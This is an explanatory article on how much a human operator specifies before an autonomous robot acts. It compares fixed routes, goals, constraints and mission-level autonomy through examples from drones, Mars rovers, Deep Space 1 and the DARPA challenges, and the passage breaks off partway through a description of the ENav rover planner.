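# Goal-oriented and mission-level autonomy for robots: how much a human should specify before a machine acts

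## What a robot can be told, from a single movement to a whole mission

In goal-oriented autonomy, a person states a result and software on the robot works out how to achieve it. Mission-level autonomy gives the robot the purpose and limits of a whole mission and lets it choose, order and revise the tasks itself. In more traditional methods, a person drives the robot by remote control or gives it an exact route. Spacecraft, drones, driverless taxis, ground robots and some weapons use these methods, often several in a single job. Engineers disagree about how much a person should specify before the robot starts to move.

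The operator is the person who instructs the robot and is responsible for the mission. The specification is everything the operator sets before the robot acts: the route, the goal, the limits, the priorities, and what to do when things go wrong. A less detailed specification saves the operator work and lets the robot respond to what it finds, but it also leaves more decisions to the software, including ones the operator never thought about.

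### One pump, five instructions

Suppose a wheeled robot with a camera stands at the gate of a chemical plant, and its operator wants to know whether a certain pump is leaking.

She can steer the robot by hand, using a joystick while she watches the camera picture. She decides when to turn and when to slow down beside the pipe rack. She doesn't need to write a plan, but the job takes her full attention until the robot is back.

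She can instead give the robot waypoints, which are fixed locations it must pass through or stop at, usually in a set order. She marks six on the site map, from the gate round the tank farm to the pump, and the robot drives from each to the next. If a delivery van is parked across the route, a simple robot stops and waits for her.

When she gives the robot a goal, she specifies only the state it must bring about, here "one metre from the pump, camera on the shaft seal", and leaves open how it gets there. Software called the planner turns the goal into a route or a sequence of actions. When the robot meets the parked van, the planner can look for another way round. This is called replanning, which means changing the route or the task order during the mission without asking the operator.

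A goal alone is rarely enough, because the shortest route to the pump may run through the solvent store, so the operator adds constraints. A hard constraint is a limit that no plan may break. A soft constraint is a preference expressed as a penalty, which the planner may incur if the alternative carries a larger one; she might penalize gravel twice as heavily as tarmac. The solvent store becomes a keep-out zone, which the robot must not enter, and the site becomes a keep-in zone, which it must not leave. In practice she would probably store either boundary as a geofence, a set of coordinates together with a response when the vehicle nears or crosses the line. Many designers also add a runtime monitor, a separate, simpler program that checks the robot's commands or position during the mission and can override the planner, so a planner fault need not send the robot into the store.

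The fourth instruction is a conditional task list, such as "Go to the pump and read the gauge; if the pressure is above eight bar, take a thermal image and raise the alarm; if steam hides the gauge, try from the other side; if the battery falls below 30 percent, come back." The robot follows whichever branch fits its sensor readings, but it cannot add a branch. If it finds a pool of unknown liquid under the pump and the operator wrote no branch for that, it carries on reading the gauge.

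Finally, she can give it a mission: by six tomorrow morning, find out which pumps in the east block need repair, put the cooling-water pumps first, stay out of the solvent store and keep enough charge to get home. She has not named individual pumps, so the robot has to decide which ones to visit and in what order. It also has to decide whether to recheck a doubtful reading and what to drop when time runs short.

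These five form only a rough ladder, because how tightly an operator specifies the route can vary independently of how tightly she specifies the tasks. For example, a conditional task list that includes an exact route for each step gives the robot less freedom of movement than a bare goal does.

### The software that fills the gaps

Software has to supply whatever the operator leaves out. A typical robot divides this work among three layers. A mission planner picks the tasks and their order, a route planner finds a path from one place to the next, and a motion controller turns the path into wheel speeds and steering angles many times a second. Instructions can enter at different levels, and the layers below work out the remaining details. Joystick commands go almost straight to the motion controller, waypoints enter just above it, goals enter at the route planner, and missions enter at the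 mission planner. A conditional task list replaces the mission planner with decisions the operator made in advance.

*Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017) describes a system of this kind from MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory. In the paper's scenario, an earthquake has broken roads and bridges, and a relief vehicle must deliver supplies while robotic scouts survey the damage. Human operators enter goals, constraints and policies. An upper planner turns the goals into a sequence of waypoints, and a lower planner finds the path between them. In the pump example a person specified the waypoint, but here one program generates waypoints for another, so a system's use of waypoints is little evidence of who chose the route.

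The example also shows how much a short instruction leaves open. The planners use a map divided into square cells, each with an estimated probability that the vehicle can cross it, and multiply the probabilities along a path to get its chance of success. A path of twenty cells at 99 percent each has about an 82 percent chance. This calculation assumes that whether one cell is passable is independent of whether its neighbour is, which is doubtful after an earthquake, when a single aftershock could close several roads at once. An operator who asks only for supplies to reach a village has accepted that assumption, very likely without knowing it. Bush and Wang's project tested its planners in simulation, so it is more useful as an illustration of the division of labour than as a guide to performance on real rubble.

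*Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) separates the layers differently, with autonomy settling who does what, when and where, and control settling how. Its example is the robotic vacuum cleaner. The machine could already vacuum, and autonomy replaced the person who directed when and where. The distinction is useful at the two ends of the stack but hard to apply in the middle, where most of the argument about specification takes place. For example, the route to the pump counts as "how" for the mission planner but as "where" for the motion controller.

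Handing the upper layers to the robot makes it harder to test. *Autonomy in Space Systems*, from the European space robotics project ADE, explains that once a machine accepts high-level commands, nobody can predict exactly which low-level commands will follow, because they depend on conditions not known beforehand. A tester can rehearse a waypoint list before the robot leaves, but a goal allows too many possible runs to rehearse them all. ADE concludes that such systems need new methods of verification.

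### Levels E1 to E4

Space engineers have tried to put these differences into a standard. *Space segment operability* (ECSS, revised October 2025), which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations maintain together, distinguishes four levels at which a spacecraft can carry out its normal operations. The last column adds the closest pump instruction for each level.

| Level | How the mission runs | What the spacecraft must be able to do | Nearest pump instruction |
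|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Under control from the ground | Obey real-time commands; hold a few deferred commands for safety | Steering by hand |
| E2 | To a plan the ground has written | Store deferred commands in an on-board schedule | Waypoints |
| E3 | Adaptively | React to events; run stored control procedures | Conditional task list |
| E4 | Goal-oriented | Replan the mission toward its goals | Mission |

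A deferred command is one that the spacecraft stores and releases later. The current definition allows release at a time or a position, while ADE's page, which reproduces an older wording of the same table, ties commands to a time. A list of commands to be released at set positions is similar to a list of waypoints.

The third pump instruction, reaching a single goal, has no row of its own in the table. A rover could have "drive to that rock" as one line in an E2 schedule and still find its own path there, since the levels classify how the whole mission unfolds, not who picks the route within a step. The standard also gives less detail on E4 than the table suggests. Alongside the levels, ECSS refers engineers to detailed requirements for the on-board schedules, control procedures and event-triggered actions used in E2 and E3, but it lists none there for the goal-oriented replanning in E4.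 A project that aims for E4 therefore has to write most of the requirements itself.

### Ten levels, and the case against levels

The best-known scale is older and comes from a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) describes ten ways a person and a computer can share a decision. At level 1 the person makes every decision and the computer only carries it out. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects an action, which the person can still ignore. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces the action in time for the person to stop it. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts and tells the person always, only if asked, or only if it judges that they should know, respectively. At level 10 it also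 judges whether to do the job at all.

Many later scales are based on this one. Its first author, Sheridan, remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. The bluntest criticism came in 2012, when a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the Department of Defense give up levels of autonomy altogether.

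The task force objected to levels of autonomy for both conceptual and practical reasons. Levels imply that a vehicle stays at one of them for a whole mission, but a mission consists of many functions running at the same time, each with its own division of work between person and machine. On the way out, for example, the pump robot avoids obstacles by itself while following the operator's waypoints. At the pump, the operator aims the camera by hand, and on the way home the robot picks its own route. No single level describes this robot, though one can still say who controls each function at each stage. On the practical side, the task force had watched the military services spend time and money debating definitions and then use the levels as roadmaps for building increasingly sophisticated machines. By its account, this drew attention away from the operator and produced brittle systems that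 needed extra staff to cover their gaps. It also thought the roadmaps misread Sheridan, who had offered a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment.

The conceptual point is hard to answer, but the practical one rests on the task force's own reading of the programmes it reviewed, and brittle military software surely has other causes too. The Board proposed that designers replace levels with a written account of which functions the person performs and which the computer performs, for each phase of a mission and each rank of user from vehicle operator to mission commander. This takes more work than quoting a number, which may be part of why people still use numbered levels. Such levels do less harm when each scale grades a single function. ECSS, for instance, has a separate pair of levels for how a spacecraft stores its data, and a spacecraft can rate high on one scale and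 low on another.

### Three questions that the scales mix

The same level number can mean unrelated things on different scales. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, the computer acts once a person approves. Marshall (1981), in *Goals for Air Force Autonomous Spacecraft*, a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also has a level 5, on a scale from 0 to 10. A satellite at that level can run without contact from the ground for 60 days with no loss of performance, or for up to six months with some loss, while recovering from faults its designers listed in advance. This definition does not involve human approval. The comparison in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) has a similar mismatch at level 3, where a car drives itself with a human as fallback, but a surgical robot waits for a human to select the plan.

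Specifying a robot's task raises at least three separate questions: how much the specification fixes, whether a person approves the plan before the robot carries it out, and whether a person can still intervene once the robot has started.

A robot given very little specification may still need approval at every step. The operator assigns it the whole east block and the mission planner proposes a tour of eleven pumps, but the robot doesn't move until she approves. Sheridan and Verplank's middle levels deal with this kind of approval, as do several recent scales for AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role, from operating the agent through approving its actions to only observing it. They treat the choice of level as a design decision separate from the agent's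 capabilities. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise has one level at which every consequential action needs approval and a higher one at which the agent acts alone within set limits on its authority. The approval level can apply whether the user specifies an exact list of steps or only a one-line purpose.

A highly autonomous machine can still be open to human intervention. ECSS requires that the ground be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually. This requirement is not tied to a level of autonomy, so it applies to an E4 spacecraft as much as to an E2 one. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes a level at which an agent has full and continuous autonomy but a human can still override it. Stopping the machine is the crudest form of intervention. The taxonomy in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement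 for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) starts with pausing while the situation changes, then moves on to taking over detailed control, temporarily altering a rule, and changing the rules for a future period. For the pump robot, these might mean waiting for the van to leave, driving round it by joystick, lowering the speed limit while a crew is working nearby, and closing the north road to the robot for all of next week.

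Whether people can intervene depends on physical facts, however much they specified in advance. A deep-space probe can pass behind the Sun, as seen from Earth, and be out of reach for days. ECSS expects such missions to continue normal operations without contact for typically ten days plus the longest of these gaps. During that time, the probe may be working through a list in which people on the ground wrote every command, yet nobody can stop it. The pump robot, on a mission it planned entirely by itself, halts when a passer-by presses its red stop button. A single scale that ranks the pump robot as "more autonomous" correctly describes how little people specified but is misleading about how much control they have. A stop button also can't reverse what has already happened, such as solvent spilling onto the ground after the robot opens a drain valve. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026)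 points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, whoever authorised it.

### Counting what an instruction leaves open

For routes, at least, one can count how much a specification leaves to the machine. Take a town of 10 by 10 blocks. A delivery robot starts at the south-west corner and must reach the north-east corner by a shortest route. Every such route is twenty blocks long, ten east and ten north, and routes differ only in the order of the moves. Their number is the number of ways to choose which ten of the twenty moves go east:

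20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756.

An operator who names only the destination leaves all of these routes open. If she adds one waypoint at the central junction, the robot has 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252 ways to get there and 252 ways to continue, so 252 × 252 = 63,504 routes remain. If she makes that junction a keep-out zone instead, she removes those routes and leaves the other 121,252. If she lists every junction along the way, one route is left.

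The number of waypoints is a poor guide to how much of the route she has fixed. Nine waypoints, one at each junction along the diagonal, still leave two choices in each of ten stages, which gives 1,024 possible routes. A single waypoint at the south-east corner leaves only one route, because the robot must go all the way east before it turns north. Limits can also conflict, as when a waypoint and a keep-out zone on the same junction leave no route.

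A real planner scores each route and picks the best. If distance is the only criterion, all 184,756 routes tie, and the choice depends on an incidental detail of the code, such as the order in which the program examines the junctions. The operator may have supposed she was leaving that choice to the robot's judgement.

If roadworks close the central junction overnight, the robot with a waypoint there has no permitted route. The robot with a full list is also stuck if its list runs through the centre, but the robot given only a destination still has 121,252 shortest routes. Suppose instead that the junction is a school crossing, which the operator knows about but forgot to mention. The robot given only a destination may drive straight over it, since 63,504 of its shortest routes do. A full list that avoided the crossing would have kept the robot away, even if the operator never recorded the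 reason.

People who work on robots weigh those two failures differently, and they fall into four groups. The first thinks the operator should specify the route, as Mars rover drivers have often done, because people can check a fixed route before anything moves. The second would have the operator specify the goal and its limits and leave the route to the machine, which can see the closed road when the operator cannot. The third wants the operator to state the intent in ordinary language and software to translate it into goals and limits. The fourth rejects any fixed answer and would adjust how much the operator specifies to suit the job, even while it is under way. The groups disagree partly about facts: how often machine-chosen routes go wrong and how badly, whether an operator can write limits that mean what she intends, and whether anything on board can enforce a keep-out zone while the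 robot is moving. Law and policy also reserve some decisions for a person, however well the machine performs.

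## The case for specifying the route

People who want the operator to specify the route argue that she can then check all of it before the robot moves. In the pump example, the operator can run her six waypoints through a simulator to see whether the robot clears the corner of the tank farm. She can tell the shift supervisor that the robot will come down the north road and past the pipe rack, so that nobody leaves a pallet there. Afterwards, she can compare the robot's actual path with the route she drew and investigate any difference.

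A fixed route also makes it easier to trace responsibility. Suppose the robot hits a fire hydrant. If the route the operator drew ran through the hydrant, the mistake was the operator's or the mapmaker's. If the route was clear and the robot left it, the robot is at fault. When planning software picks the route, there are more possible causes. The operator may have left out a constraint or set a penalty too low, or the software may have a bug, any of which could cause the same collision.

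Some jobs require a robot to follow a particular route, not just reach a destination. *CoPlanVLM* (2026), which describes path planning for teams of robots, points out that a planner that always returns the most efficient path to a goal cannot represent an instruction to patrol a region, loop round an object or keep to the right of a rack of boxes. If a guard robot starts at the gate and its only goal is to end there, it can meet that goal without patrolling. However, software picks the intermediate waypoints in the paper's system, so this supports specifying waypoints but not necessarily having a person write them.

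### A drone mission, item by item

In MAVLink, an open protocol for messages between drones and the computers that control them, an operator specifies a route as a numbered list of items. The *Mission (Plan) Protocol* calls this list a mission. Navigation items move the drone, for example to a waypoint or down to a landing. "Do" items trigger an immediate action, such as a change of speed. Condition items pause the list, for instance until a set delay has passed. To inspect a radio mast, an operator might write five items: fly to a point near the mast, slow down, circle or hover there for 30 seconds, fly back, and land.

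Each item has a command number and up to seven parameters. For a waypoint, the last three are latitude, longitude and altitude. The protocol stores latitude and longitude in ten-millionths of a degree, which is about a centimetre of latitude. Few drones can hold a position that exactly, so a waypoint also has an acceptance radius, the distance at which the autopilot counts the point as reached. *Messages V2*, the drone maker Parrot's list of commands its aircraft accept, treats this as a sphere around the point, with a default radius of 5 metres. If the operator puts a waypoint 3 metres past the corner of a building and keeps the default, the drone may turn towards the next waypoint 2 metres before it has cleared the corner.

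Other parameters determine what the drone does at the point, such as how long it waits and which way it faces. Manufacturers don't support all of them. Parrot's aircraft, for example, ignore the waiting time in a waypoint item. MAVLink also has separate items for waiting, which make a multicopter stop at the point but a fixed-wing drone circle it.

To load a mission, the operator's computer, called the ground station, sends the number of items. The drone requests them one by one, in order, and acknowledges the complete list. The protocol requires a new mission to arrive in full before it replaces the old one. The autopilot can also issue an identifier for its stored plan, so the ground station can later confirm that both have the same version. PX4, an open-source autopilot, also tests whether the mission is feasible, at upload and again just before the start, and a failed test blocks the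 flight, according to its *Missions*. In the air, the drone reports the number of each item it reaches.

These checks make it fairly likely that the drone flies the route the operator approved, but they don't guarantee it. MAVLink's documentation lists several ways ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, departs from the protocol. An upload that fails partway can leave a mixture of the old and new missions. Even after a successful upload, the stored mission may differ slightly from the one sent, because ArduPilot rounds some values. ArduPilot also accepts mission items that the vehicle type can't carry out, then skips them in flight. A careful operator would therefore download the mission from the drone and review that copy.

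### When the radio link fails

The operator also has to decide beforehand what the drone should do if it loses its link to the ground. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes the usual sequence. Once the link has been silent for a set time, the drone holds its position or circles for a few seconds so that someone can notice and take over. It then does what the operator chose, which can be to stay there, return, land or cut the motors. The operator can also set it to ignore the loss in certain flight modes.

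ArduPilot similarly reacts, by default, after five seconds without the ground station's regular "heartbeat" message, and the operator can set it to return, land or continue the mission. According to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, the drone does not go back to its earlier mode when contact resumes, so if it has started for home, it keeps going until someone gives it another instruction.

A fixed route is especially useful if the drone continues its mission after losing its link, since people on the ground can still work out roughly where it is. If it returns or lands instead, it leaves the route that the operator checked and announced, possibly above a road or a lake. The operator therefore needs to check the return route as carefully as the outbound one. PX4's *Simulate Failsafes* explains how to rehearse a lost link in simulation.

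### How people plan a drive on Mars

Nobody can steer a Mars rover by joystick, because a signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes each way (Buntz, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, 2026). Instead, human "drivers" have planned routes in advance for 28 years. They usually space waypoints no more than 100 metres apart, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rovers.

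*Proposing new path-planning metrics for operating rovers on Mars* (Muñoz, Bellutta and R-Moreno, 2023) describes the planning day, mainly from experience with the rovers Opportunity and Curiosity. The team begins with the pictures and telemetry that the rover sent the day before. Software computes slopes from pairs of images and classifies the ground from orbital photographs. Drivers limit slope according to the type of ground, avoiding bedrock at 25 degrees or more and sand at 12 degrees or more.

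Planning software on Earth then turns this information into a cost map and proposes a path between waypoints the scientists and operators have chosen. The drivers account for risks the map leaves out. For example, they consider a path above a field of rocks more dangerous than one below it because the rover could slide into the rocks. They also avoid narrow passages, which leave no room to manoeuvre if the drive goes wrong.

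Next they convert the path into commands, each a distance at a set heading, and run these in a simulator that predicts the rover's position and tilt. They set limits on tilt and wheel slip at which the rover must stop. The whole team goes through the commands parameter by parameter and watches an animation of the drive. Another engineer merges the drive with the day's other activities and checks for conflicts, and at around 15:00 everyone meets for a final review. After transmission, the rover drives without human help. Perseverance, the newest rover, finds its own way around rocks between waypoints on most of its drives, so its planners specify the waypoints rather than the exact path.

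### The drives of December 2025

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following waypoints that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had written. *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, published by Anthropic, reports that JPL's engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude analysed overhead images, built a path from ten-metre segments, then reviewed and revised it. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL developed for an earlier pair of rovers.

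JPL's engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. The simulation tested whether the commands suited the rover's flight software, projected its position along the route and checked for hazards. The engineers also reviewed the plans themselves and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. At one narrow corridor, pictures taken from the ground, which the model had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides, so the drivers divided the route more finely there.

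JPL's announcement differs slightly from Anthropic's account. It describes a safe route created "without the input of human route planners" from the same imagery those planners use. Anthropic reports that people corrected the route and that the model lacked one set of images. Anthropic's account is more believable on both points because the company would benefit from a more impressive story, so it is fair to say that the model drafted the route and people edited it.

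The route was complete before the rover moved, which matters to the case for specification because engineers could simulate it, change it and take responsibility for sending it, as they would with a colleague's draft. They could also compare it with the route the rover actually took, and NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows both routes for 10 December on one orbital image. So someone can want people to approve every route in advance and still accept routes drawn by a machine.

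Still, two drives totalling 456 metres are not much evidence. Neither Anthropic nor JPL compares the AI's route with a human-drawn route over the same ground, and the engineers only estimate that the method will halve planning time. Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. A driver who draws a route has to look at every stretch of it, while someone approving the fiftieth good draft in a row might not. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, August 2026) still described NASA as testing an AI tool for preparing routes.

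### Summerland Trail

A simulation with many variables can still get the terrain wrong. Perseverance's planners met this problem in late September 2024, when they sent the rover up the western wall of Jezero Crater by a route they named Summerland Trail. NASA's *Just Keep Roving* called it a "relatively obstacle-free path". In *Roving on the Edge*, a paper about the climb, Maimone, Verma and other JPL engineers recall that the team had judged it simple to cross. The slope was moderate, at first 15 to 20 degrees, and the surface looked like loose ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had both crossed before.

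The slope Perseverance was climbing turned out to be much less cohesive than it looked. The rover's wheels slipped, and drive after drive ended in a fault, even though the planners had raised the amount of slip it would tolerate. On several days it covered only about half the distance it would have on a less slippery surface, and once it completed only 20 percent of the planned route, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Looks Back While Climbing Slippery Slope* (2024).

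Muñoz and colleagues' slope limits help explain how experienced people got this wrong. A slope of 15 to 20 degrees is acceptable on bedrock but too steep on sand, so the decision depended almost entirely on the type of ground, which the planners had to infer from its appearance. A simulation would have repeated the error unless someone had already entered the correct soil type.

On 3 October the planners had the rover try driving backwards, crossing the slope at an angle and keeping to the northern edge of the trail. All three improved its grip. The northern edge helped most, probably because larger rocks lay close to the surface there, though the team had liked the trail for its lack of obstacles. The rover reached the top. At another site, Midtoya, it slipped by more than 94 percent on slopes of about 20 degrees, advancing less than 6 metres for every 100 metres of wheel travel, and the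 scientists gave up on the bedrock they had hoped to reach.

Summerland Trail is weaker evidence against fixed routes than it first appears, because an onboard planner with the same map would probably have chosen the same slope. The slip limits also worked, stopping the rover so that people could decide what to do next. Stopping doesn't always save a rover. Spirit, an earlier rover, sank into soft soil in 2009, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it. At Summerland Trail, a rover with more freedom might have tried the northern edge the same afternoon, but only if its programmers had thought to treat rocks as a source of grip.

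### The cost of waiting for people

The stronger objection is how long people take to respond. A fault report can reach Earth in minutes, but Muñoz and colleagues explain that operators see it the next day, because they plan in daily cycles. If the rover stops ten metres into a drive, it loses the rest of that day's driving.

Near the top of the climb, for example, Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground too featureless for it to measure its own movement by comparing camera images. The crossing took three drives between 25 November and 3 December 2024, and the first two ended in faults. For the third, the planners switched off the usual protection and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. The ground was firm, and they knew from the rover's mechanical design that it could free itself even after 20 metres of turning its wheels without moving forward. The delay was a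 serious drawback, but few engineers would want a rover to switch off its own protection without being told to.

Relying on people also makes a robot's work vulnerable to closures and staff losses. In January 2025, wildfires closed JPL, and the mission suspended rover operations for twelve days. Maimone and colleagues also report that 25 people left the robotic operations team over the period they cover, a 53 percent reduction, and that budget cuts allowed the mission to replace only 40 percent of them. A team that short of staff has good reason to want software that drafts routes.

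Fixed timetables have a similar drawback. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes software that lets the rover reschedule its activities on the spot, which reduces wasted time and energy. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10 percent. That figure reflects changes to the order and timing of tasks, not the choice of route, so it is only a rough guide to how much fixed routes reduce productivity.

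On Earth the wait is usually much shorter. If the pump robot meets a parked van on one run in ten and its operator answers within a minute, the fixed route causes almost no delay. A rover that drives once a day and meets surprises at the same rate must cut short one driving day in ten. But if the pump robot's operator is looking after thirty robots, her answer can take an hour instead of a minute.

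Even a mission that has no time to wait may need people who can plan a route by hand. From 20 March to 24 May 2024, Perseverance could not choose its own route because the ground was too steep or too rocky for the limits its engineers had set on autonomous navigation.

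## The case for specifying the goal and its limits

*Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perseverance averaged 43 metres a drive during those two months, when people drew the whole path, compared with 130 metres on the 143 drives it had steered for itself. The comparison is unfair to the people, who took over only because the ground was so bad. But the rover's planner had failed there partly because engineers had limited it to slopes of 16 degrees. They based that limit on the worst performance of a Curiosity test rover in pure sand, Maimone and colleagues explain. After they relaxed the planner's limits, Perseverance steered itself up slopes of more than 20 degrees. Those who favour giving the robot a goal conclude that when a robot is too cautious, its operator should correct its limits and still let it choose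 the route.

The main argument is that a robot has a better view of the ground than the people planning its route. Perseverance's human planners use orbital maps with a resolution of 30 to 60 centimetres per pixel, so a rock the size of a football takes up less than one pixel. The rover takes about one pair of close-up images for every metre it drives. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues) reports that a 200-metre drive produces more than 250 megabytes of images, and that the team usually requests only every fifth pair. The rover's onboard planner therefore has several times as many close-up images as the team will receive, and has them while it can still change direction.

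Slow or broken radio links strengthen the argument. A robot that can find its own way keeps working behind a hill or inside a tunnel, and a drone can reroute around a no-fly zone that appears after take-off. Larger fleets strengthen it too. If the pump operator looks after thirty robots that each make four trips in an eight-hour shift, and a careful route takes her five minutes to draw, she needs ten hours to draw them all. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about Mars, where a larger fleet would need either far more people on Earth or more autonomy on board.

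### The planning problem

To find a route or a sequence of tasks, a planner needs a description of the robot's situation, which engineers call its state. For the pump robot this might be its position, heading and battery charge. Each action moves the robot from one state to another and has a cost, such as time, energy or wear. The operator supplies a set of goal states, G, and a set of forbidden states, F. Starting from the present state s₀, the planner looks for the actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ that minimise the total cost

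c(s₀, a₁) + c(s₁, a₂) + … + c(sₙ₋₁, aₙ)

subject to three conditions:

- sᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) at every step, where f is the planner's model of what each action does;
- sₙ is in G, so the robot ends at the goal;
- no sᵢ is in F, so the robot never enters a forbidden state on the way.

Suppose three routes lead from the gate to the pump: 120 metres of tarmac through the solvent store, 300 metres of tarmac by the north road, and 180 metres of gravel by the south track. Tarmac costs 1 per metre and gravel costs 2. The route through the store has the lowest cost, 120, but the store lies in F. The north road costs 300 and the south track 360, so the robot takes the north road. After 100 metres, the parked van blocks its way. The planner adds the blocked stretch to F and replans from the robot's current position. Returning to the gate and taking the south track costs 100 + 360 = 460, and the robot takes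 this route without calling anyone.

It matters that the store is a hard constraint. If the operator had instead added a penalty of 200 for entering it, the route through the store would have totaled 320 in the same example, and the robot would have correctly chosen the north road in a test run. But with the van in the way, going back and through the store would total 420, compared with 460 for avoiding it, so the robot would drive through the solvent store.

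When no sequence of actions meets all the conditions, the planner should report this and the robot should stop, although stopping can look like a malfunction to someone waiting for a gauge reading.

The weak part of the formula is f. A planner that expects ten turns of the wheels to move a rover ten lengths forward will be wrong on loose sand, as the people planning the Summerland Trail drives were. A robot can correct many such errors by measuring its actual position and replanning every few seconds, but this doesn't help if the first wrong move has already put it in F.

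### Planning from goals aboard Deep Space 1

Besides places, the states in the formula can also describe which instruments are on, which way a spacecraft points and what it has finished. The plan is then a timetable. NASA tried this in May 1999 with Remote Agent, software that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of one week. Ground controllers normally sent the probe timed commands, but for the experiment they sent goals, such as periods of thrust from its ion engine and pictures of asteroids for navigation.

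Remote Agent had three main parts. The planner turned the goals into a timetable that respected the probe's limits. For instance, Deep Space 1 had to turn its whole body to aim the camera, so it couldn't photograph an asteroid while its engine had to point somewhere else. The executive carried out the timetable, breaking each activity into detailed commands and running several at once. Livingstone held a model of the hardware. It compared sensor readings with the model's predictions, worked out which component had most likely failed, and suggested a repair. If the executive couldn't complete the timetable even after a repair, it requested a new one from the planner.

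The experiment began on 17 May. The next day, the ion engine kept running past its scheduled stop, and the controllers noticed and halted Remote Agent. The fault was in the executive, where two parts of the program, running at the same time, had each ended up waiting for the other. One part was supposed to check whether an event had happened and, if not, sleep until a signal woke it. But the event could happen between the check and the sleep. When it did, the signal came before that part was asleep, so nothing woke it afterward and the program never sent the command to stop the engine.

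The engineers had not seen this fault in ground tests because it occurred only when two events happened in a particular order. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had found an error of the same pattern in a different part of the executive, using a program that systematically checks possible orders of events. Ordinary test runs are a poor way to find such errors, which supports ADE's warning about testing machines that accept high-level commands.

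On 21 May the team simulated three failures in a shorter test. Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that had stopped responding, ignored a sensor that was giving false readings, and switched to controlling the probe's attitude without a thruster that was stuck. By the end it had met all the experiment's objectives.

Both sides can use this history. A fixed list of commands would have needed a much simpler executive, with fewer places where a timing error could go unnoticed. But a fixed list can't handle a stuck thruster unless someone wrote a response beforehand, and probes usually respond to the unexpected by shutting down everything inessential and waiting for instructions from Earth. Neither the goals nor the planner's timetable caused trouble. Still, the test lasted a few days, the team had chosen the failures, and people on the ground had to step in once.

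### From a corridor to a road map

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held three races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007 and left more of the route planning to the vehicles in the last one.

The first two races crossed desert. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a Route Definition Data File, which listed waypoints and set a speed limit and the width of the corridor vehicles had to stay inside for each stretch. In 2005 the file had nearly 3,000 waypoints for a 212-kilometre course, about one every 70 metres. DARPA had therefore done the route-finding, and the vehicles had to stay on the road, avoid rocks and choose a safe speed. Even this was very hard at first. In 2004 the best vehicle covered about 12 kilometres of the 229-kilometre course, but a year later five vehicles finished.

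Stanford's Stanley won the 2005 race in just under seven hours. People on the Carnegie Mellon team had used their allotted two hours to review the route on computers and adjust the path and speeds, and the team's two vehicles finished 11 and 20 minutes after Stanley. Human preparation was evidently not a great handicap, but the vehicles differed in too many other ways to conclude much from the result.

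For the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race on the streets of a closed air base in California, DARPA split the instructions into two files. One was a road map with lanes, stop signs, parking areas and numbered checkpoints. The other, which teams received only minutes before the start, listed the checkpoints to visit, in order. The vehicle chose the streets between them, and if it found one blocked, it had to turn round and look for another way. Vehicles also had to obey traffic rules, and officials could stop any of them by radio. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course.

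A checkpoint is still a waypoint, since the vehicle has to pass through it. In the desert, a single corridor joined each point to the next, and the planner could move the vehicle only a few metres to either side. On the air base, a network of streets joined the checkpoints, so the planner could choose a route between them that DARPA's staff had not set.

### How ENav chooses a path on Mars

Perseverance's planner, ENav (Enhanced Navigation), has been used far more than either of these. People give it a point to reach, limits on things like tilt, and any keep-in or keep-out zones. It then repeats a short cycle until the rover arrives or runs out of time. Abcouwer and colleagues describe the version they used in their experiments.

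The cycle starts with a height map. Two cameras photograph the ground from slightly different positions, and software uses the differences between the pictures to calculate the distance to each visible point. ENav sorts these points into the cells of a grid around the rover and gives each cell the average height of its points.

From this it builds a cost map, which has larger cells and covers more ground. A cell costs more if it is tilted, rough or slow to cross. Its cost is infinite if it is extremely tilted, outside a keep-in zone or inside a keep-out zone. The cells with infinite cost make up the set F in the formula. Ground that the rover hasn't photographed costs more than ground it knows is flat, but the cost is finite because otherwise the rover could never drive towards anything it hadn't already seen.

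Next ENav lists candidate paths. Perseverance cannot steer while its wheels are driving it forward, so it moves in arcs of constant curvature or turns on the spot. Each candidate starts with one of 14 turns, one of which is no turn at all. One of 11 arcs follows, each three metres long, and then another of the 11. That gives

14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694

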